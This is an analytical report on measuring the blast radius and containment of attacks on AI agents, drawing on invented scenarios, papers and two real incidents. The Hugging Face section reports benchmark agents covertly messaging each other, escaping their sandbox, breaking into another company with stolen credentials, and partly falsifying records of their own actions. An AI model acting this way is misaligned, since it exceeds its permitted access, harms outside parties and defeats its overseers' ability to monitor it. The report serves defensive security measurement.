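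Detectors can judge an agent's activity against a behavioural baseline, which is a record of what the agent normally does. The 2026 guidance from the SANS Institute and AWS, as reported by Help Net Security, recommends monitoring the riskiest agents first and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. It warns that models of human behaviour don't apply to agents, because an AI coding tool that starts many processes at once can look suspicious even when it works as intended. It also proposes measuring "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Unlike dwell time, which starts when an intruder arrives, this measure covers the whole period of exposure, even if nobody attacks.

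Thirty days is a reasonable minimum for a baseline, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. A quarterly task may not run in that period and will then raise a false alarm when it next runs. If an intruder is already present, the baseline may include their activity as normal, which is a realistic concern given the 122-day median for espionage. The agents are also running during those 30 days, so the team should report a separate, lower detection rate for that period.

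AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. This is sensible because a change of model or tools can make an old baseline useless. But every update also changes the detector, so teams should rerun their known attacks after each one. For this purpose, AWS recommends a monitoring service that it sells, but its post gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Inside the blast radius or beside it

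Detection probably belongs in the realised radius, because an attack reaches less if someone stops it early. For example, stopping the thirty-minute attack after ten minutes cuts the number of records sent out by two-thirds.

The potential radius should leave out detection, because a monitor that fails overnight doesn't change what the attacker can reach. Multiplying the 100 points of potential reach by the 48 per cent chance of missing the whole chain would give a radius of 48 points. That would wrongly count an attack that someone notices at the refund as having reached nothing, even though the customer data has already gone by then.

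Reporting detection alongside the radius, rather than within it, also avoids counting detection twice. Nagaraj and Lee already include the chance of timely detection in severity, so a team that used their formula and also reduced the radius for detection would apply the discount twice. For the invented company, the clearest statement is that an attacker could reach 100 points' worth of components, and that staff have a 28 per cent chance of noticing before any data leaves and a 52 per cent chance by the time of the refund. If the alerts share a log, those chances could be as low as 20 and 30 per cent.

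## How well the attack can be contained

Noticing the attack on the invented company helps only if someone then stops it, whereas narrower permissions limit the damage even if nobody notices. Containment effectiveness can measure either kind of control. It is the share of the harm that the control removes:

containment effectiveness = 1 − (harm with the control ÷ harm without it).

Harm can be any quantity the team measures, such as records sent out, false payments or expected reach. A result of 100 per cent means the control removed all the harm, and 0 means it made no difference. The result is negative if the control increases the harm, for example if suspending one agent passes its work to another with broader permissions.

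To measure how well a control contains an attack, the team has to run the same attack with and without it. If one attack took 3,000 records and a later one took 300 after the company installed a filter, the filter may have removed 90 per cent of the harm, or the second attacker may have written a less persuasive email. Agents also respond differently to the same text from one run to the next, so the team should run each version many times and compare the averages.

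The two versions need the same foothold and goal, but they can take different routes. If the company stops the billing agent from reading the memory store, an attack scripted to use a false note will always fail, and the control will score 100 per cent. A real attacker would try the tickets instead. Testers should therefore be free to change route when the control blocks them.

### Two controls compared

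Suppose the company is choosing between two controls. One isolates the memory store from the billing agent. The other moves part of the customer database into an archive that the support agent can't open, which reduces the weight of the customer data within reach from 30 points to 15.

Closing the memory route lowers the attacker's chance of reaching the billing agent from 0.344 to 0.18, which reduces expected reach to 30 + 55 × 0.18 = 39.9 points. Closing off the archive instead lowers expected reach by 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 points, to 35.4.

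| Control | Expected reach | Containment effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | – |
| Isolate memory from the billing agent | 39.9 | 18% |
| Halve the customer data within reach | 35.4 | 28% |
| Isolate both memory and tickets from the billing agent | 30.0 | 39% |
| Isolate memory and halve the customer data | 26.4 | 46% |

The archive is the stronger measure because it protects data that the attacker would reach nine times in ten. Isolating the memory store closes one route to the ledger, the most valuable component, but the attacker had only about a 28 per cent chance of reaching the ledger even without this measure, and the ticket route remains open.

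Isolating the archive also reduces expected reach more than isolating the memory store does if the memory and ticket routes aren't independent. Isolating the memory store removes only 3 per cent of expected reach if every attack that works through tickets would also have worked through memory, and 22 per cent if the two routes never succeed on the same occasion. Isolating the archive removes between 27 and 33 per cent in all these cases.

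Testing controls one at a time can understate their value. Isolating memory alone removes 9.0 points and isolating tickets alone removes 7.9, but isolating both removes 18.9, because neither route can then substitute for the other.

Halving the weight of the data is different from halving the number of records. If a record with bank details counts ten times as much as one with contact details, archiving the 10,000 records with bank details reduces the weight as much as archiving 100,000 contact records. To halve the weight, the company could archive all 10,000 records with bank details and 45,000 contact records.

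### Limits on delegation

Narrow permissions, isolation and spending caps are limits that a company sets before an attack. Their main advantage over responding to an attack is that they don't depend on an alert. After several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own.

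One such limit comes from the theorem in *Bounded Agents* that a sub-agent's radius always lies within that of the agent that delegated to it. An agent's permissions and remaining budget determine its radius, so the proof has two parts:

- A sub-agent receives only the permissions that its own role and the delegating agent have in common, so its scope can't be wider than the delegating agent's.
- Its budget ceiling can't be higher, and whatever the delegating agent has already spent counts against it, so its remaining budget can't be larger.

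The same argument applies to every further delegation.

The theorem assumes that infrastructure outside the model calculates the scopes, tracks budget use and gives each resource the same "blast" value for every agent. It also assumes that the attacker cannot compromise or bypass that infrastructure. The theorem allows the radius to stay the same. The paper's default setting lowers the budget ceiling by 30 per cent at each delegation. With a ceiling of 0.9 and none of the budget used, an agent could use a customer record (valued at 0.72), outgoing email (0.78) or the production database (0.88). A sub-agent's ceiling would be 0.63, which rules out all three.

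The paper's own implementation gave the expected result in 99 test scenarios with two to eight delegations. This is evidence that the code follows the model, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker couldn't get around it.

Only the running tally limits the total. The values of the three resources above add up to 2.38, but an agent that sends an email has only 0.12 left, so it can't use either of the others.

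Even with the tally, the limit is incomplete. Each resource has a fixed value regardless of how much data is taken, so a query for one customer counts as much toward the limit as a query for all 200,000. The theorem also compares each sub-agent only with the agent that delegated to it, so two sub-agents working in parallel, each allowed 0.9 on a separate tally, could use 1.8 between them. A single tally for the whole session would prevent this.

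*Bounded Agents* also tests its full set of checks by running the same attacks with and without them. The test inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run on the AgentDojo benchmark, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The published success rates convert to containment effectiveness as follows:

| Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks | Containment effectiveness |
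|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% | 100% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% | 90% |
| Altering data | 90.5% | 12.1% | 87% |

Most of this protection comes from rules that the theorem doesn't cover. One set of rules forbids combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. Another blocks actions unrelated to the user's declared task.

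The list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all data-theft attacks, but leaving out a single pair let 39.9 per cent of them succeed. The rules also apply only within one session, so an agent can read data in one session and send it in the next. For the same reason, they would probably miss the false note in the invented company if the support agent writes it in one session and the billing agent reads it in a later one.

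### When other agents have read the bad output

During an attack, a team can revoke tokens, block outgoing traffic, suspend agents and restore data. Suspending the hijacked agent, the obvious first step, may come too late. If the billing agent has already read the support agent's false note, it can still make the payment after the support agent stops.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing attacks that spread between agents. Airlock records what each agent reads. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces that output forward to every agent that has used it, directly or through others. It can then pause all the affected agents (a "full quarantine") or look for the least disruptive set of blocks that separates them from the actions the operator wants to protect (an "optimized cut").

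In one experiment, a planning agent gave a household assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant answered users' questions and controlled a desk lamp, and its memory carried the error from one request to the next. An independent automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. These are the averages from five runs in which the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work:

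| Response | Bad lamp commands | Lamp containment | Answers affected by the error | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | – | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's faulty output | 13 | 0% | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 15% | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 100% | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 100% | 0 | 10 |
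| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 100% | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the planner's output achieved nothing because the assistant already had the schedule. Stopping the whole team and full quarantine both prevented wrong answers, but only by keeping the assistant from answering at all. The optimized cut kept the assistant running, but the error still affected nearly all of its answers.

The optimized cut contains all of the harm if harm means lamp commands, but only about 1 per cent if it means wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues chose to protect only device commands. In the invented company, the support agent's replies can carry customer data to an attacker, so the company would also have to list email as a protected action.

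When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, blocking the planner's output, did best. It prevented every bad lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct. Airlock also prevented the bad commands, but in either mode it stopped the assistant from reading the schedule in only one run out of five, so only 9 answers were correct on average.

The researchers also tested Airlock with language models that prepared real meeting rooms from a corrupted calendar. The model that read the false booking accepted it in every run. Without containment, agents running on Gemma 4 and three commercial models took 75 wrong actions after the alert in 20 runs, but with Airlock they took none. The optimized cut let the assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine left all six unanswered.

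These results assume an alert that correctly identifies the source. In 36 runs where the alert identified only a later symptom, 9 still had bad actions after Airlock or a simplified version of it responded. Zhan and colleagues also exclude attackers who target the containment system, so the 100 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for those attackers.

A response's containment effectiveness covers only attacks that trigger an alert. If an alert comes in time for half of all attacks and the response removes all the harm from those attacks, it removes 50 per cent of the harm overall.

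### The race between spread and response

A response prevents an action only if it takes effect first. When Airlock chooses where to cut, it counts a block only if

current time + planning allowance + delay in applying the block < earliest time of the harmful action.

In the household experiment, the first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert. Instructions could take 2.3 seconds to reach the busiest machine, which left enough time to stop the command. But in a stress test with 63 agents, Airlock's record of who had read what fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of bad actions after the alert. Zhan and colleagues put the practical limit of their prototype at roughly ten agents on three machines.

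A stolen or misused token can also keep working after it is revoked. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they accept it until it expires. Revocation time should therefore be measured from the decision to revoke the token until the last service rejects it.

If staff revoke the support agent's tokens 10 minutes into the 30-minute attack on the invented company, and every service rejects them immediately, containment is 67 per cent. If the mail service accepts the old token until minute 25, 2,500 of the 3,000 records leave, and containment falls to 17 per cent. Blocking outgoing email at minute 10 would keep containment at 67 per cent. Suspending the agent at minute 10 would do the same, unless the attacker had copied the token and could use it elsewhere.

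The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice counts API keys, access granted through other services, remote-login keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential blast radius. A team should measure separately how long each of these takes to revoke, because deleting a key may leave a session open. DIGIT reports that the advice also recommends the shortest practical lifetime for credentials, which limits how long a revoked token can keep working.

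The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. A team can measure this by recording the time from the shutdown order to the agent's last action. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, whose company sells agent security, argues that agents should not be deployed without evidence that shutdown and revocation work.

The SANS Institute and AWS propose measuring attack surface minutes, which cover a longer period because the count starts when the weakness appears. If the invented company opens its memory store to every agent at 9 a.m. on Monday and restricts it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, it accumulates 2,880 attack surface minutes. According to Help Net Security, companies following the guidance use the measure to decide when to replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring, or manual responses with automatic ones.

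How much harm an extra minute allows depends on the attack. If the support agent is emailing records out, stopping it in half the time halves the loss. A false payment may take a single call, so a weakness open for one minute can be as costly as one open for two days. For payments, the more useful measure is how often the control acts before the money leaves the bank.

Stopping the attack doesn't restore normal service, so the team should separately measure recovery time, which runs from containment until the system is working with correct data again. In the household experiment, Airlock stopped every bad lamp command after the late alert, but the assistant gave no correct answers for the rest of the run because the corrupted schedule was still in its memory, which Airlock doesn't repair.

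Restoring an earlier saved state can repair the damage from an attack, but the agents may then repeat actions. Zhan and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. After the rollback, the agents eventually completed the healthy work, but they reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside systems. If the invented company rolled back its billing agent, it might pay the same refunds twice.

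### The cost of containment

Switching everything off contains an attack completely, so a containment figure means little without a measure of how much legitimate work the control stopped. In 54 runs of multi-agent workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted a run as clean only if no bad action reached a protected system after the alert. They also measured how much of the healthy work at risk finished without a restart.

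| Response | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future connections | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop all later tasks that depend on the source | 54 | 38% |
| Block every protected action | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

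The last two rows differ less than the medians suggest. In 48 matched pairs of runs, the optimized cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine (95 per cent interval −1.8 to 10.6), so the difference could be due to chance. The optimized cut had a clear advantage only when affected agents kept starting new tasks. In ten such runs, it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54 per cent.

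Limits set beforehand make an agent less useful even when there is no attack. With the checks in *Bounded Agents*, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions that needed permission. A real reviewer would also take time and sometimes approve the wrong action.

Automatic responses do the most harm when alerts are unreliable. The invented company's detector of malicious calls raises about 66 false alarms for each real one. Connecting an automatic shutdown to that detector would be worthwhile only if stopping one malicious call prevented more harm than about 66 false shutdowns caused.

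If the company's two agents normally run 24 hours a day and each alert suspends one of them for five minutes, they would complete only about 5,300 of their 10,000 daily calls. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to keep the agents offline.

The SANS and AWS guidance nevertheless recommends "circuit breakers", which automatically suspend an agent once it crosses a set threshold. For serious incidents, it recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and restricting data all at once. AWS also says some responses need human judgement. The NCSC suggests rating each defensive action by how much it could disrupt, and automating the least risky first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, cautions that more research is still needed on how to prove that an action is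 low-risk.

For the invented company, a reasonable compromise is to hold a suspicious refund automatically and let an analyst decide whether to suspend the billing agent. A false alarm then delays one customer's refund instead of stopping all billing. Email is harder, because holding a suspicious reply keeps customer data from leaving the company but also delays the support agent's main work. The company should measure how many legitimate replies the hold would delay before turning it on for email.

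## Two real incidents measured on the same dimensions

The invented company has a figture for every dimension only because the figures were made up. After a real incident, each party sees only part of what happened and publishes only some of that. Several public reports exist on both the theft of access tokens from the chat agent Drift in August 2025 and the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, but they leave gaps in the account of each incident.

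Some of the values were measured, meaning someone counted them or read them from logs, and others were inferred from other published facts. Most of the measured values come from companies describing their own failures.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, which stores records of their clients and support cases. For each connection, Drift holds a token that gives it access to the customer's account.

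According to a Salesloft statement reported by The Hacker News (2025), an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. The intruder did this without steering the model behind the chat agent, so the blast radius depended on what the tokens allowed.

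*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an account of the incident by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Such a search would find secrets like the payment token pasted into a ticket at the invented company. On 9 August the intruder also accessed email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

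Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, but only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September. The figure of 700 is closer to a potential radius, and 22 is a lower bound on the realised radius, since a company can lose data without announcing it.

The tokens let the intruder read and export records, and delete the query jobs used for the export. Larsen and colleagues don't say whether the tokens also allowed changes to customers' records, or how many records the intruder took in total. They reproduce one query that could return up to 10,000 support cases, but that limit applies only to a single request.

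They also don't say when anyone first noticed the theft. Someone must have noticed by 20 August, so discovery took at most 12 days from the first known export. Revocation took about five months from the intruder's first access to GitHub.

That revocation seems to have been incomplete. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also misused tokens for Drift's email connection, and it revoked those separately. Two limits in place before the attack worked better. The email tokens could open only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not the rest of each customer's domain. Mandiant also verified that Salesloft's main application was technically separate from Drift, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

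### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in isolated sandboxes with some safeguards switched off, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

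The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they found that they could leave notes in a shared store of software packages. From 8 July, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. They broke into Hugging Face using these credentials and flaws in its own systems.

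Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigation found that about 1,200 of them used the improvised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

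No outside attacker was involved, so this was an accident from OpenAI's side. But the agents looked for ways around every obstacle, as an attacker would. A team estimating the reach of a malfunctioning agent therefore shouldn't assume it will stay close to its task.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together. In a second cluster they created a workload with access to the host machine's files. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

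Accounts of what data was taken changed over time. OpenAI first said that its models had breached the production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's summary, reports that Hugging Face later found that the agents had reached an internal database, but that network restrictions had kept them out of the main one. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks. The only customer records read were operational metadata from searches.

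"Five datasets" counts only customer content, so it leaves out the four private code repositories that OpenAI says the agents downloaded, and all the credentials. It also doesn't show who else obtained the data. The agents stored some of their material in public repositories on Hugging Face. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat intelligence firm's account, describes how the firm's monitoring copied 510 objects from two of these repositories, including stolen files that were largely intact. Deleting the repositories wouldn't remove those copies.

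### Who noticed, and who stopped it

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dated the detection to "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This last change suggests but doesn't prove that a signal went unanswered over the weekend.

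OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't have to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents got out through a different flaw.

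A third alert, on 19 July, concerned separate activity inside OpenAI. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which helped OpenAI recognise that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the evaluation that day.

Hugging Face's response may deserve less credit for ending the attack than the dates suggest. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off access, and they don't know why. The attack wound down afterwards. Without knowing why those runs ended, nobody can calculate what share of the harm the response prevented.

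### Two and a half days or four and a half

Published durations for the incident differ because they are counted from different events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* covers 17,613 recovered actions over almost four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. But the company also writes of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

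Both figures are right. The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face, mainly setting up a base in a poorly protected application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Dubach's plain-language summary of the incident dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of access to 13 July. According to the daily counts reproduced in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, so at least 28 per cent of the 17,613 actions came before they entered production.

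OpenAI's account starts on 8 July, while the first action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Time zones may explain the difference, since it was still the evening of 8 July in California. Two and a half days is the right duration for the radius at Hugging Face, but four and a half days is better for the campaign outside OpenAI.

An average of about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents would be meaningless, because Hugging Face counted actions it could recover from its own logs and from the Modal customer's application, while Wijk and colleagues identified participants from OpenAI's records. The two counts describe the attacker's size and effort rather than the blast radius, since one agent with the right credential could have reached as much.

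### Both incidents in one table

| Dimension | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | 22 companies confirmed by September (measured); more than 700 potentially affected (inferred) | 41 workers and at least one host machine at Hugging Face (measured) |
| Privilege level | Read and export customer records (measured); right to change them (unknown) | Administrator-equivalent in one cluster, host access in another (measured) |
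| Data exposed | Salesforce records, support cases and a few mailboxes (measured); number of records (unknown) | Five customer datasets and four private code repositories (measured); total volume (unknown) |
| Lateral movement | GitHub account to Drift's cloud to customers' accounts (measured); number of components (unknown) | One worker to 40 more and into several clusters (measured); full number of components (unknown) |
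| Likelihood of detection | Probability (unknown); noticed within 12 days of the first known export (inferred) | Probability (unknown); noticed by Hugging Face about two days after entry (inferred) |
| Effectiveness of containment | Share of harm removed (unknown); main tokens revoked after 12 days (measured) | Share of harm removed (unknown); access ended after about two and a half days (measured) |

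The detection row lists times because a probability can't be estimated from one incident. If the deadline is the moment data first left, the defenders missed it in both incidents. Drift's tokens still worked 12 days after the first export, and Hugging Face cut off access only after the agents had put private data in public repositories.

### How the order changes

The Drift theft affected more organisations than the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, even counting only the 22 confirmed companies. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident centred on one company, though OpenAI's own infrastructure was also compromised. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services as well, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

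The Hugging Face intrusion ranks higher on privilege. An administrator of a cluster can change or stop what runs there, whereas the Drift intruder is known only to have read and exported records. OpenAI says the agents went from first running code on a single worker to having administrator and host access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A response within a day would be excellent for most intrusions, but it would have come too late to prevent that access.

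The Drift theft probably took more customer data, but no record counts are available. This is an inference from comparing "large volumes" taken from many companies with five datasets taken from one. The comparison is also an unfair test of the two systems because the Drift intruder was seeking data and credentials, while the agents were seeking help with a benchmark. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A thief with the same access to Hugging Face might have taken far more.

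The order by time to containment depends on when the clock starts:

| Clock | Drift | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| From first known theft or entry until the victim's access route closed | 12 days | About 2.5 days |
| From first known compromise at the source until the source was contained | About 5 months | 24 days |

The second row counts time from the intruder's first access to Salesloft's GitHub account in March, and from the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store on 26 June. The Hugging Face incident was shorter by either measure. But someone who compared OpenAI's 24 days with Drift's 12 would wrongly conclude that it was longer, even though both figures are correct. This mistake is easy to make because each company's report starts from the event that mattered most to it.

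### What the permissions would have shown

Much of the Drift breach's blast radius was visible in advance. SpecterOps, a security company that maps attack paths, argues in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that any customer who enabled Drift created a route from Salesloft's cloud into its own Salesforce account. The customer could have checked what Drift's tokens gave access to and treated all of that as exposed if Salesloft were ever breached. Salesloft could have counted the customers whose tokens it held in one place.

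Such an estimate would also have corrected the first public one. On 26 August, Google relayed Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as potentially compromised. The first statement was based on the misuse investigators had seen so far, whereas a list of the tokens Drift held would have shown the wider exposure from the start.

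Permissions alone wouldn't have shown which passwords customers had left in their support cases. Finding them requires searching the text of the cases. Google recommended this after the theft, and any customer could have done it before.

At Hugging Face, a review of permissions could have found the most damaging step. According to ZenML, a software company that catalogues AI deployments, several clusters shared one credential with the highest administrator rights, so anyone who obtained it could control all of them, regardless of how they got in. An estimate could also have correctly relied on the network restrictions on the main database, which were visible in advance, but not on those around the code repositories, because the agents used stolen credentials to join the private network and get past them. An estimate should count a network restriction only if nothing within the attacker's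 reach would let them get past it.

OpenAI's agents officially had no direct internet access. But they all shared one credential for a package store that could fetch files from outside, so the store was a potential confused deputy. An analyst could have drawn that edge in an attack graph without knowing about the particular flaw. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet once. Every agent could also write to the store and read what the others wrote, as with the invented company's memory store.

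The probability that agents would use these routes was much harder to estimate. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start such a message board. In a test with 300 runs, there would be a 97 per cent chance that no agent would start one, but among 20,000 agents there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one would. One agent set up the main board, and hundreds that might never have started one joined it. A permissions list doesn't show how likely agents are to start or join a board, and a small test would probably miss both behaviours.

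### What is still missing

For Drift, most of the gaps are facts that haven't been disclosed. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder entered its GitHub account or Drift's cloud environment, or why the tokens were stored there. Without the first two facts, outsiders can't estimate how likely each step was or which control would have stopped it. The intruder deleted query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found that the logs were unaffected, so each customer could in principle work out what data it lost. A total would require hundreds of companies to do this in the same way and publish the results.

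The Hugging Face records are more detailed, but they are less complete than the count of 17,613 actions might suggest, because it includes only what investigators recovered. The threat intelligence firm's 510 objects come from a window of less than nine hours. Wijk and colleagues were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

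Their investigation did not extend to confirming OpenAI's account, and they didn't see the company's report before publication. The most useful additions would be the time of Hugging Face's first alert, which would show how long the alert went unanswered, and the reason so many runs ended on 12 July, which would show how much of the attack was left to stop.

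## Scoring systems that give a chain one number

The Drift theft ranks above the Hugging Face intrusion on some dimensions and below it on others. A security team with hundreds of possible attack chains to rank usually wants one number for each chain instead of six. Most such numbers are based on CVSS, the 0-to-10 standard for rating software flaws.

### What CVSS 4.0 rates

CVSS rates one flaw at a time. According to CrowdStrike, the current version, 4.0, came out in November 2023. An analyst first rates how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker can attack over a network, what privileges they need beforehand and whether a user has to do something. The analyst then rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether the service keeps running) as none, low or high.

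In CVSS 4.0, the scorer fills in the harm ratings twice, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for "subsequent systems", meaning any others that the attack harms. The second set is the closest CVSS comes to measuring a blast radius, but it doesn't record how many other systems are harmed.

Harm to other systems may also add little to the score. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the example of a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of one system. That flaw already scores 9.3 out of 10, so even the worst harm to every connected system could add only 0.7.

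Analysts also have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by the standard's owner, FIRST, gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a website's database. The guide usually treats the website and database as one system if they share credentials. By the same reasoning, the invented company's customer database could count as part of the support agent, and its loss would then add nothing to the ratings for other systems.

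The guide tells analysts to stop counting harm at the outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The analyst should rate this only as a loss of confidentiality unless they know of somewhere the attacker can use the password. This rule limits guesswork, but it leaves out the further access that made the Drift tokens serious.

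FIRST warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. A company can adjust the score for known attacks and its own environment, but the adjustment may be small. In one example, keeping a vulnerable database off the internet lowers the score from 5.1 to 4.9.

### Combining the scores of several flaws

FIRST's guide to CVSS lets analysts combine flaws that an attacker uses one after another, although chains are not a formal part of CVSS. The analyst lists each flaw with its own score, then rates the whole chain using the least restrictive conditions for exploitation and the most serious harm.

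The guide's example chains two flaws. Flaw A gives full control of a computer, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Flaw B lets a remote attacker with no account run code on the computer if a user opens or views something, but it does little harm on its own. An attacker who exploits B can then exploit A, so the chain's score combines the conditions for exploiting B with the harm from A.

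The guide's example is more sensible than its rule. Taken literally, the "least restrictive" conditions would include no user interaction, because flaw A needs none. The example correctly keeps the user interaction requirement for the chain, because the attacker has to start with flaw B, which does need it. A clearer rule would use the conditions of whichever flaw the attacker exploits first.

Either way, the combined score leaves out what happens between the entry and the final harm. For the invented company, it would combine the ease of sending an email with the harm of a false payment. The score would not change if the billing agent obeyed 1% of false notes instead of 40%, or if the route to the ledger had six steps instead of three.

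### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. OWASP argues that a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an autonomous agent, because the agent could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

In version 0.8, the assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent | Scores 1 if the agent |
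|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Always has a person in the loop | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Has read-only tools or none | Has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Plans and calls tools from natural-language prompts |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on many signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies widely, with weak safeguards |
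| Opacity | Is fully traceable | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Keeps long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | Has one fixed identity | Can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Has a fixed configuration | Can change its tools or run code it has written |

The sum of these ratings determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills. OWASP calls the added points the Agentic AI Risk Score, or AARS:

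AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. The default threat multiplier is 0.97 and the default mitigation factor is 1. A score of 9.0 or higher is Critical, 7.0 or higher is High, 4.0 or higher is Medium and anything lower is Low, as in CVSS.

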